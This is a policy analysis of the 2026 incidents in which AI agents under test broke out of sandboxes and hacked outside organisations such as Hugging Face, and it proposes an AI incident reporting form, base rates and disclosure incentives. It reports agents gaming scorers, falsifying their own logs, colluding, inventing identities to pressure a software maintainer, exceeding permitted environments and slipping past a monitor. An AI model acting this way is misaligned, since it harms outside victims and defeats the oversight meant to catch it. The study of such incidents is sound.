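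In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the July 19 alert, but the announcement didn't mention the earlier alerts. A Reuters investigation, summarized by Paganini (2026), reported on July 27 that OpenAI hadn't recognized its own role until after Hugging Face had contained the attack and the FBI knew about it. OpenAI said the story had "several inaccuracies" but didn't specify them. The timeline OpenAI published a month later supports the story's main point.

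More details came out in stages. On July 28, OpenAI added that its models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. The same day, the technology chief of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, said that an OpenAI agent had hacked one of Modal's customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Hugging Face published a 23-page account of the attack at about that time, while OpenAI's update consisted of seven bullet points, as Fortune (2026) noted. OpenAI's full report, published on August 26, described the missed warnings and revealed that agents had read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its monitoring tool.

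### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI also let outsiders examine what its models had done. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

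OpenAI had said in July that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system.

OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from June 26 through July 13, which excluded the agents' behavior in May and their break-in to OpenAI's own systems on July 19. It also excluded its own handling of the incident. The company could redact any nonpublic information except the general scope and terms of the investigation, although the investigators wrote that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the cases they noted. The first set of records they received was incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a fuller one after they pointed this out.

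Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, though they stand by their findings. FSAP's inspectors don't face this pressure, because a registered laboratory can't refuse to let them in.

### Anthropic went looking

Anthropic began searching its own records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Its review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic contacted the victims on July 27 and published its account on July 30.

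Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by then had noticed anything. In one incident, a public software registry had automatically removed a malicious package that a model uploaded, but its operators presumably couldn't tell that the package came from an AI company's test. Without Anthropic's search, these incidents might never have been discovered.

The search missed a fourth case, an attack from January. Anthropic found it in August, in a set of transcripts it hadn't checked, while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The public heard about the attack on September 9, roughly eight months after it happened.

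By then Anthropic had also changed its explanation. The tests were supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a fault in the models' own behavior). In September it concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed, and that it had been trying to disclose the incidents quickly.

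A single report due within seven days, like Form 3, would probably have captured only the companies' early versions of events. Anthropic's report would have been due by July 31 and would have included three incidents and an explanation that the company later revised. OpenAI's would have been due on July 27, a day before it told the public about the four other accounts. Canada's two-stage system, in which laboratories report first and explain the causes later, would suit incidents like these better.

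A reporting deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident would not have revealed the January attack any earlier, because nobody noticed the attack for months. Anthropic's records contained the evidence, but the company generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the fact, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In the earlier formula, the main problem was *d*, the share of incidents that staff detect.

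### AISI, Meta and Google

AISI caught its incident fastest. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI told GitHub, where this happened, before publishing the report.

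AISI openly describes its own mistakes in the report. It had deliberately given the models internet access, hadn't reconsidered this quickly enough as models improved, and had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. AISI doesn't sell AI models, so it probably has less to lose from admitting mistakes than a developer would.

Much less is known about Meta's incident. On August 5, The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that one of Meta's models had hacked another company, and Meta confirmed it the same day (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called Meta's statement very brief and vague, but Meta promised a full retrospective (Fortune, 2026).

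Two days later, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask when the company had detected the attack, when it had notified the victim, and whether it had told any federal agency. The select agent rules require a laboratory to notify a federal agency of any theft, loss or release.

Even later, in September, Google acknowledged that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May, according to Willison (2026).

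The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google all happened in tests involving the same contractor, Irregular. Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed. If Anthropic had been required to report to a regulator in July, the regulator could have asked Irregular which other developers it worked for, and might then have learned of Google's incident about two months before the public did. Google may have known by then, but no public record shows when it found out.

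### Does SB 53's wording really exclude the July break-in?

California said that the attack on Hugging Face didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho. The law's wording clearly supports this for three of the four kinds of critical safety incident. There are no known deaths or injuries, which rules out the clauses on model weights and loss of control, and the reported damage is far below the scale that the catastrophic risk clause requires.

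The clause on deception is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require harm. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to falsify or delete the records of their own actions. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators assessed, agents had falsified some entries.

OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, that the falsifications were small, and that they didn't show the increased catastrophic risk that the clause requires. But people also use those records to find out what a model did, and the clause exempts only tests designed to elicit deception, while this test measured hacking. The state's conclusion is therefore defensible, though the clause can be read either way. OpenAI may not have known about the falsified records when it first disclosed the attack. If the clause did apply, the 15 days would have started only when OpenAI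 discovered them.

The other incidents fit SB 53 even less well. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to conceal their actions. In AISI's test, a model deceived a software maintainer, but the law counts only deception of the model's developer.

### No known theft of weights

None of these disclosures describes anyone stealing model weights. Anthropic said Claude did not copy itself out in any of the three incidents the company reported in July. OpenAI's timeline of key events lists no copying of its weights, although its agents gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems. OpenAI later encrypted the main model involved and restricted access to it.

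This is weak evidence about how often theft happens. Anthropic and OpenAI were investigating what their models had done to other people's systems, which is not how a developer would look for an outside thief. A developer may also never notice that someone has copied its weights, and even if it did notice, SB 53 usually wouldn't require it to report the theft. Anthropic still lists weight theft among the usual risks it must guard against.

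### Subpoenas, a lawsuit and investigations

By early August, a group of Republican state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the attack. Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena later that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI had meanwhile paused some of its model work and delayed the release of its next model, Astra.

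California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state alleges the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit shows that a state can sue a developer without an incident reporting law, but OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR had already published detailed accounts of what happened before California sued.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers the kind of testing involved, according to The Next Web. If they are right, the Commission may have little power over the incidents that prompted its plans.

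Governor Newsom's September order on AI safety revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

### Did the companies say more than they had to?

Anthropic searched for and announced attacks that two of its victims hadn't noticed, though it could probably have kept quiet without breaking SB 53. OpenAI published a dated list of its own missed warnings. Both companies gave outside investigators access to internal records. The public now knows far more about why these incidents happened than about any of the 273 select agent releases that laboratories reported in 2024.

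But the public learned only what the companies, their victims or their employees chose to reveal. Hugging Face published before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible, and Meta confirmed its incident only once a news outlet had the story. Even Anthropic began its search in response to OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI would probably have found its link to the attack eventually, since the July 19 alert came from its own monitoring, but it is less certain that it would then have told the public. Hugging Face's chief executive said he had asked OpenAI to release redacted records of what the agents did, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI could decide whether to publish them.

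The amount of detail also depended on the company. Anthropic published one full transcript, whereas Meta's first statement didn't name the victim. A regulator would have little information for comparing the two incidents, even though the same contractor's mistake caused both.

Both readings fit the evidence. The companies were often open about the incidents they chose to disclose, but this doesn't show how many others they found and didn't disclose.

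The lawsuits could make future accounts less informative. Bloomberg's report named OpenAI and Anthropic, which had published the most about their incidents, as the targets of the planned European investigations, and didn't name Meta or Google. This may simply reflect how serious the incidents were, especially OpenAI's. Legal pressure also didn't stop OpenAI from publishing its August report in the same week as Alabama's subpoena. But California sued OpenAI less than three months after that report, and the next developer that finds an attack in its records will know that.

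## What would an AI version count, and would it give base rates?

An AI version of the select agent categories could count unauthorized copying of model weights as theft, copies or credentials that a developer can't account for as loss, and models acting outside their permitted environment as release. With only ten or so developers reporting, it would take decades to estimate a useful rate for weight theft. More frequent incidents, such as models getting out of their test environments, could have usable rates within a year or two if developers also recorded how many tests they ran.

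### Theft that leaves nothing missing

The nearest equivalent of a stolen vial is an unauthorized copy of a model's weights. A laboratory that reports a loss on Form 3 gives the date of its last inventory, which narrows down when the vial disappeared. An inventory doesn't help detect or date copying, because the original files stay in place.

Instead, a developer has to detect the data as it leaves. Anthropic requires two people to authorize access to weights, and it limits how much data can flow out of the computing environments that hold them. Weight files are very large, so a thief who copied them quickly would probably exceed the limit, but slower copying might not. If a thief could send out 1 gigabyte an hour unnoticed (an invented figure), copying a model of 1,000 gigabytes would take about six weeks. A report of "no evidence of copying" therefore means little unless the developer also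 states whether it has complete records of outgoing traffic for the period.

The definition also leaves out people who use a model without copying it. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors who had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the flaw stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Because nobody took any weights, the definition would not cover this incident.

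This case isn't a theft under the translated definition. It isn't a release either, because the model stayed where it was and answered its users. One could call the key a lost credential, but Anthropic hadn't mislaid anything. An AI form would need a fourth category for unauthorized use. (The case may also be the one in which a private chat group reportedly got access to Mythos that month, so anyone counting from press reports could easily count it twice.)

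### Copies and credentials that nobody can account for

A loss would be a copy of the weights, or a credential that gives access to them, that the developer can't account for. To notice a loss, the developer needs a list of what ought to exist, which could be complicated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes models offered through the company's own service and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, with special versions on two classified Amazon networks. Servers presumably load and delete copies as demand changes, so the correct number of copies could differ from hour to hour. It would be more practical to keep an inventory of the places where weights may be stored and the people who may open them.

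Credentials are hard to count because a single incident can expose so many. OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets stored in the company's own systems during the July incident, which a regulator could record as one loss or as 956. The developer can also cancel an exposed key within minutes, whereas a missing vial stays dangerous until someone finds or destroys it. A sensible rule would cover only credentials that give access to model weights, unreleased models or monitoring systems, and would record how long each one kept working after it was exposed.

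Developers can also lose track of activity without losing any object. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off Anthropic's biological weapons filters on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The setting also stopped the company from logging the conversations that the filters would have flagged. About 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges with the models in that time. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts, it found no clearly concerning misuse.

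A laboratory that skipped its inventory for eleven months would have broken the rules but wouldn't necessarily have a loss to report. An AI incident form should include similar gaps in monitoring because they affect the base rate. Hours in which nobody could have noticed an incident shouldn't be counted as incident-free.

### Where does a model's permitted environment end?

FSAP defines a release partly by physical barriers, such as the safety cabinet and the laboratory walls. An AI developer has similar layers: the sandbox, the company's own network, the open internet and other organizations' systems. OpenAI's models broke through these layers to reach Hugging Face.

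In Anthropic's incidents, a misconfiguration had left what Anthropic called an "open path" to the internet, so there was no barrier to break through. Anthropic pointed out that the UK AI Security Institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. If a release were defined as getting past a working barrier, neither set of attacks would count.

A definition based on permission would include all of them. But it works only if someone has written down what the model may do, and in Anthropic's tests none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. Instructions can also conflict. OpenAI described a model that had one instruction to post its results only on an internal channel and another to post them on a public website. The model found a vulnerability in its sandbox and posted them publicly. This should count as a release because the model got past a barrier, even though one instruction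 told it to post publicly.

Incidents are also difficult to count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved the questions of when an incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Anthropic, for example, counts four incidents across seven test runs, because four of the runs attacked the same company. A regulator interested in causes might record a single failure, because all seven runs used tests from the same contractor.

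The range can be far wider when ordinary users are involved. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) searched a public database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. It found 12 matching entries for 2025 and estimated that they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. One of the entries was based on an OpenAI statement about its users.

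The simplest rule for frontier developers would be to file one report for each cause an investigation identifies, with separate boxes for the number of runs, agents and victims. Form 3 similarly records one release and the number of people exposed.

### A one-page form

Several published proposals would help in designing an AI version. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) recommends standard categories for domain, severity and root cause. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) defines incidents as events that caused or could have caused harm, which includes near misses. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that investigators need logs of what an agent did, details of the system, and information about its tools. Public incident databases do not contain any of this information.

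Sidhu and colleagues go furthest by providing a complete template. A reporter marks each report as initial, follow-up or final, and an identification number links related reports. Reporters can mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. Sidhu and colleagues also found ambiguities in the European Commission's forms, where "end date" could mean the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. The Commission has had a template for general-purpose models since November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

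Some of this work needs adapting because it starts too late in a model's life. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) groups frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and risky life science research, but proposes reporting only after deployment. The monitoring guidelines from Sidhu and colleagues also begin at deployment, but the attacks that companies disclosed in 2026 happened during testing.

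The draft below combines parts of Form 3 with parts of the template by Sidhu and colleagues. The company and the incident are fictional.

| Field | What to enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Report | Initial, follow-up or final; incident number | Follow-up, 2027-014 |
| 2. Developer | Name and responsible official | Larch AI, head of security |
| 3. Category | Weights copied; copy or credential unaccounted for; model outside its permitted environment; unauthorized use; near miss | Model outside its permitted environment |
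| 4. Dates | Start, detection, end of access (each known, estimated or unknown) | May 3 (estimated), May 6 (known), May 6 (known) |
| 5. Model | Version; released or not; tools available | Research model 7, unreleased; command line, code editor |
| 6. Permitted environment | What the model was allowed to reach, and where this was written down before the run | One test machine, no network; test plan of April 28 |
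| 7. Furthest point reached | Test environment; developer's network; internet; another organization's systems | Developer's network |
| 8. Weights | Copied, not copied or unknown; are the records of outgoing traffic complete? | Not copied; records complete |
| 9. Credentials | Number exposed, what they open, time until canceled | One, for a software build server; three days |
| 10. Extent | Runs, agents, outside organizations and people affected | 14 runs, 14 agents, no outsiders |
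| 11. Detection | Automated monitor; staff; outsider; later search | Staff member noticed unfamiliar jobs on the server |
| 12. Causes | Tick all that apply and explain: configuration, software flaw, credentials, instructions, model behavior, contractor, monitoring, management, unknown | Credentials, monitoring, management: an old key was left in a shared file, and no team was responsible for removing it |
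| 13. Earlier events | Any similar event or near miss in the past year, reported or not | One run in March, which staff judged harmless |
| 14. Action | What has changed; could other developers have the same problem? | Key canceled, files searched; yes, the test software is widely used |
| 15. Exposure | Similar runs in the past year, agent-hours, share monitored | 2,000 runs, about 5,000 hours, 90 percent |
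| 16. Severity | Low: stayed in the developer's systems. Moderate: reached outside systems. High: weights copied, data taken or anyone harmed | Low |
| 17. Certification | Signature of the responsible official | Signed May 27 |

Field 12 lists the developer's own management as a possible cause, as Canada's laboratory form does. Fields 13 and 16 add a question about near misses and definitions of the severity levels, both of which Form 3 lacks.

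Larch AI could have sent its first report on May 7 with fields 1 to 11 and "unknown" under causes, and added the rest in this follow-up.

Field 11 would help a regulator judge how many incidents developers miss. If nearly all of a developer's reports came from outsiders, its own monitoring would probably be poor. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

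Field 15 makes it possible to calculate a rate. Larch AI had 14 escapes in 2,000 runs, or 0.7 percent. If all 14 occurred in the 1,800 runs it monitored, the rate among those runs was 0.8 percent, which is the better estimate.

This form is for counting incidents and learning from them. A developer that finds someone copying its weights should phone immediately rather than rely on the form. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, warns that people often confuse incident reporting with incident response and information sharing, and end up with a system that does none of them well.

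### What can ten developers measure?

Suppose that ten developers report for a year and none has a theft of weights. The rule of three puts the 95 percent upper bound at 3 divided by the number of developer-years:

3 / 10 = 30 percent per developer-year

If ten developers go a year without a theft, each developer's annual risk could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The rule of three, an approximation that works best with large numbers, puts this bound at 30 percent. Lowering the bound to 1 percent requires about 300 developer-years without a theft, which is 30 years for ten developers.

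Rates are much easier to estimate for more common incidents. If the ten developers report 50 lesser incidents in a year, the standard error is about the square root of 50, or 7, which is 14 percent of the total. The rate is then 5 incidents per developer-year, give or take 0.7. The total would have to rise to about 72 the following year for the increase to be unlikely to be due to chance.

CDC oversaw 275 registered entities between 2013 and 2015. The table repeats the calculation for 275 reporters, again with five incidents a year each.

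| | 10 reporters | 275 reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on thefts per reporter after one year without any | 30% | 1.1% |
| Years without a theft needed to bring the bound to 1% | 30 | 1.1 |
| Upper bound on yearly thefts in the whole group after one year | 3 | 3 |
| Lesser incidents in a year | 50 | 1,375 |
| Standard error of that count | 14% | 2.7% |

The third row is the same for both groups. A larger pool gives a much better estimate of the risk to a typical member, but a year without thefts is still consistent with up to three a year across the group. Estimating how likely it is that *anyone's* weights will be stolen next year takes more years of records, not more reporters.

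These calculations also assume that developers notice and report every theft. If they detected only one copying in five, the 30 percent bound on reported thefts would rise to 1.5 actual thefts per developer per year, which rules out almost nothing. With 275 reporters and the same detection rate, the bound would be 5.5 percent.

The 14 percent error for lesser incidents is too small if the incidents share causes. Anthropic, Meta and Google all had incidents in tests involving the same contractor. If the 50 incidents came from ten mistakes that caused five each, the regulator would have only ten independent observations, and the error would be one over the square root of ten, or 32 percent. One report per cause, as suggested above, would let the regulator count the independent observations.

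A regulator could therefore publish usable rates for escapes from test environments, unauthorized use and exposed credentials, if developers have dozens of them a year and define them the same way. For weight theft and attacks that seriously harm outsiders, it could publish only a count and an upper bound. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, and the range for weight theft would very likely be wider than that.

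### Which denominator?

The developer-year is easy to count, but it treats a company with one model in testing the same as a company with twenty. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the lack of denominators the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. Regulators can calculate crash rates for self-driving cars because companies record miles driven. For medical AI, Santoro considers using the number of model outputs, clinical decisions the model informs, or patient visits in which it plays a part as the denominator, and the same harms would give a different rate under each.

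Frontier developers have a similar choice.

| Denominator | Most useful for | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-years | Comparing years when nothing better exists | Ignores how much each developer does |
| People with access to weights | Theft by insiders | Unclear whether contractors and cloud companies' staff count |
| Stored copies | Lost copies | The number keeps changing, and one badly guarded copy may carry most of the risk |
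| Agent-hours | Models leaving their environment during long tasks | Faster models do more in an hour |
| Test runs | Incidents during testing | Runs differ in length and danger |

Anthropic's incidents show how much the rate depends on this choice. Its first search found six runs in which the model attacked real organizations, among 141,006 in which it could have had internet access, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic later found a seventh run, then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, a rate almost 3,000 times lower than the first. The wider search included many transcripts in which the model had no reason to attack anyone.

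Even the first denominator is probably too broad. A break-in required both a working internet connection and a task that involved hacking, but the 141,006 runs were those in which internet access was merely possible. The UK AI Security Institute tested models that definitely had access and found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 percent. The two organizations counted different things, and not all of the Institute's unsanctioned actions were break-ins, but the gap between 8 percent and one in 23,500 is far too wide for a regulator to average the two rates.

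Duration also matters, because a model that works for a day has more chances to find an open connection than one that answers a question in ten seconds. Anthropic reports that its seven runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. For long tasks, agent-hours would therefore be a fairer denominator than runs. Agent-hours could be misleading if faster hardware let a model try twice as many things in the same hour, and the number of actions would then be a better denominator.

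To make analysts state these choices, Mengesha and colleagues propose writing each question in a standard form: among certain subjects with a certain opportunity for harm, how many events happened in a given period? For the July break-in, a regulator might ask: "Among hacking tests that ran for more than an hour on a machine with a network connection, in how many did a model enter a system outside the test each quarter?" Ten developers could all answer that, but each would need better records of its tests than Anthropic apparently had in July, when its first search missed a set of transcripts.

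At least one company already has figures close to a usable rate. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its agents' internal coding sessions over five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 set off moderate-severity alerts, many during deliberate tests of the monitor, and none set off an alert of the highest severity. If there were at least 20 million sessions, the rate of moderate alerts was at most one in 20,000, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in 7 million for the highest-severity alerts.

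That is a rate of alerts, which could be lower than the rate of misbehavior. OpenAI checked its monitor against reports from employees, and it had flagged every interaction they reported. The same arithmetic applies to this useful test. If employees had reported 30 interactions (SecurityBrief doesn't give the number), catching all 30 would suggest that the monitor misses no more than 10 percent of incidents like those. It might miss more of the subtle incidents that employees also overlook. When Anthropic tried a new type of monitor on records of its own incidents, the monitor missed the attack by Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

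### Old rates expire quickly

A laboratory needlestick in 2026 is much like one in 2006, so FSAP can learn from twenty years of reports. Frontier developers, however, replace their models several times a year. Anthropic rebuilt part of the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and ran other models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so rates outside the simulation could differ. But a regulator that used the Mythos 5 rate to predict its successor's behavior in this simulation would have been wrong by a factor of more than two within months.

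Newer models aren't always safer. The OpenAI model that posted its results publicly took an hour to find a way out of its sandbox. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task, so their staying inside would have been poor evidence that this one would too.

Security changes quickly too. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found signs of the problem, and a month later it had introduced new monitoring and stricter requirements for contractors. Those changes should make incidents rarer, so the rate before July is a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

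This undermines the plan to wait 30 years for a good estimate of theft. If a regulator considers only the last two years relevant, ten developers provide at most 20 developer-years of useful evidence, so the upper bound never falls below 15 percent. With 275 reporters, two years would bring it to about 0.5 percent.

This problem is smaller for test runs because developers perform so many of them. A developer that runs 10,000 comparable tests on one model and has 50 escapes can estimate that model's escape rate to within about 14 percent before the model is replaced. A regulator would therefore do better to ask for rates by model and quarter than for a pooled yearly total.

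### Anonymity with ten reporters

FSAP can publish that registered entities had 83 releases in 2024 without exposing any of the 230 entities. With only ten developers, a total can identify the company that reported the incident even without naming it. If a state publishes that there was a single theft of weights, journalists will call all ten companies. Nine will have good reason to deny it, so the tenth can be identified because it can only decline to comment.

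Developers can also work out each other's figures by subtraction. If a yearly report gives 12 escapes across two companies, the one that reported nine knows that the other reported three. Breaking the total down by type of model, cause or month makes the figures more useful, but it also makes this easier. Descriptions of incidents identify developers even more easily. Anyone who followed the news in July 2026 would recognize "a model that broke into a platform for sharing AI models during a hacking test" without being given a name.

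The denominators are sensitive as well. Competitors could use the number of agent-hours or test runs to estimate how much computing power a company uses for testing, and perhaps how close it is to releasing a model. Developers might agree to give these figures to a regulator in confidence but object to publishing them.

A regulator could combine several years or types of incident to avoid identifying individual companies. But combining years mixes models that behave differently, which makes the published rate less useful. California will have to weigh confidentiality against usefulness in its first yearly report in 2027, probably with very few incidents.

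Publishing trends would reveal less than publishing totals. Mengesha and colleagues recommend comparing how fast harm and exposure are growing, then describing the risk as, for example, "escalating" or "receding". A regulator could report that escapes per test run had fallen since the previous year without publishing the confidential figures. A trend can also be accurate when reporting is incomplete, if the share of incidents reported stays steady. With ten developers, though, a single company that changed its monitoring or its reporting policy could reverse the published trend.

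## Would AI developers report fully or only the minimum?

Developers would probably report as little as they could about incidents that nobody outside the company is likely to discover, and say more about attacks on outsiders, who might trace them to the company. California's maximum penalty is too small to make much difference. Companies would probably omit most of the missing information legally, by reading definitions narrowly, investigating slowly or choosing vague words.

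### When is silence cheaper?

A company that cares only about money gains by reporting an incident when

*R* < *q* × *D*

where *R* is the expected cost of reporting, *q* is the chance that someone discovers an incident the company has concealed, and *D* is what discovery would then cost the company.

Suppose a model built by Larch AI, the fictional developer that filled in the draft form, gets out of a test and disrupts a hospital's computers, and a patient is injured. SB 53 requires a report, and Larch AI has enough revenue for the law's penalties to apply. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is real, but all the other figures below are invented.

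Reporting would cost Larch AI $20 million: $3 million for lawyers and an investigation, $5 million for a delayed product, and $12 million in expected lawsuits. If it doesn't report and someone finds out, it would lose $100 million: the $1 million penalty and $99 million in larger lawsuits and lost business. With a 10 percent chance of discovery, not reporting would cost $10 million on average, half as much as reporting. Reporting becomes cheaper only when the chance of discovery exceeds 20 percent.

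| Change to the example | Cost of reporting | Chance of discovery | Cost of discovery | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20m | 10% | $100m | $10m | Silence |
| Discovery is more likely | $20m | 30% | $100m | $30m | Reporting |
| Maximum penalty rises to $10m | $20m | 10% | $109m | $10.9m | Silence |
| Discovery also leads to a suspension costing $150m | $20m | 10% | $250m | $25m | Reporting |
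| Nobody can use the report in a lawsuit, which saves $11m | $9m | 10% | $100m | $10m | Reporting |

SB 53's penalty adds only $100,000 to a developer's expected cost of not reporting an incident. California would have to raise the penalty above $101 million for the penalty alone to make reporting cheaper than not reporting.

Protection from lawsuits works in this example because Larch AI gets it only by reporting. If a law also protected companies that don't report, *D* would fall along with *R*, and the incentive could disappear. CIRCIA, the federal law on cyberattacks, avoids this by denying those companies its protections.

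Larch AI's choice also changes if it has concealed several incidents. Suppose there are five such incidents, each with a 10 percent chance of discovery, and that investigators who discover one will find the rest. The chance that at least one is discovered is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41 percent. If each exposed incident costs $100 million, concealment costs an average of $205 million, compared with $100 million for reporting all five. A regulator that can demand records after one discovery therefore makes concealment much riskier for a company with many incidents.

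Real companies don't know *q*, and their managers don't decide by calculation alone. Some would report an injury because they thought it was right. Others might ignore a lawsuit that could arrive after they had left. The inequality is useful for working out which rules would push a company towards reporting, but not for predicting what any one company will do.

### Laboratories have more to lose by hiding an incident

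A laboratory that hides a release can lose its registration and the right to work with select agents. SB 53 gives California no comparable power to stop a developer from training models. In the example, the threat of a suspension is enough to change Larch AI's decision. But a laboratory may fear that its own report will lead to punishment, as some entities told HHS OIG, so the threat of losing its registration can also discourage reporting.

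Laboratories also face regular inspections, which SB 53 doesn't provide for, though inspectors can still miss things, as they did at Texas A&M.

Outsiders, however, are more likely to notice some AI incidents than they are to notice a needlestick. A model that attacks another organization leaves traces on computers that its developer doesn't control. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its systems before OpenAI recognized its own role in it. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes another case, in which the nonprofit research lab Transluce used public records to show that AI agents had been probing data providers for vulnerabilities as early as March 2026. The earliest previously known activity of this kind was in May.

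These traces exist only if the model reaches outsiders. If it stays on the developer's network, or if someone quietly copies its weights, only employees and any thief are likely to know. For these incidents *q* could be close to zero. Even outside victims may not notice, as two of Anthropic's victims did not.

Developers probably have more to lose from reporting than registered entities do. Most registered entities aren't companies, and a state public health laboratory has no investors who might be alarmed by a report. A developer needs investors to pay for its computing power, and it might have to report an incident just before it raises money or releases a model. A full account of an incident could also reveal to competitors how the developer trains and tests its models.

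The risk of lawsuits also gives AI developers stronger reasons than laboratories to keep quiet about internal incidents. Most laboratory releases affect only the laboratory's own staff, if anyone. An escaped model may harm other companies, which have lawyers, and states may sue too, as California sued OpenAI. If the incident is an attack on outsiders, the greater chance of detection could outweigh those reasons.

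### How a company can say little without hiding an incident

A company can avoid outright concealment, which means knowingly failing to send a legally required report, and still tell the regulator very little. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that whoever operates an AI agent also controls the record of what it did and decides how to label an incident and when to disclose it. Each of these powers gives the company an opportunity to report defensively.

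The label matters most under a law with high thresholds. Lemieux and Abouzeid examined 18 incidents and judged that nearly all appeared to fall outside SB 53, although they left a full legal analysis to others. If they are right, SB 53 would have let developers leave almost all of them unreported. Developers also have some choice in doubtful cases. SB 53's deception clause exempts evaluations designed to elicit deception, so a developer that describes more of its tests that way has fewer incidents to report.

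SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so the deadline depends on what counts as discovery. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and on-call staff let the test continue. A cautious lawyer would probably say that discovery came later, when somebody understood what the alert meant. Under that reading, a company could delay a report by giving the investigation a low priority.

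Developers sometimes report late because investigating takes time. OpenAI has said that reviewing "petabytes of agent activity logs" will take months, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid, and it has been notifying dozens of third parties. Outsiders cannot tell whether such a review is slow because of the volume of material or because the developer is reluctant to report. Some behavior may also never enter the records that staff check. In the training runs behind two cases that OpenAI disclosed, its monitors covered only 20 percent of samples.

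A developer can keep readers uninformed even when every statement it makes is defensible. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that, in the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement did match the central estimate, and it came from a risk report rather than an incident report. But a developer could describe an incident the same way, giving its best guess and omitting its doubts.

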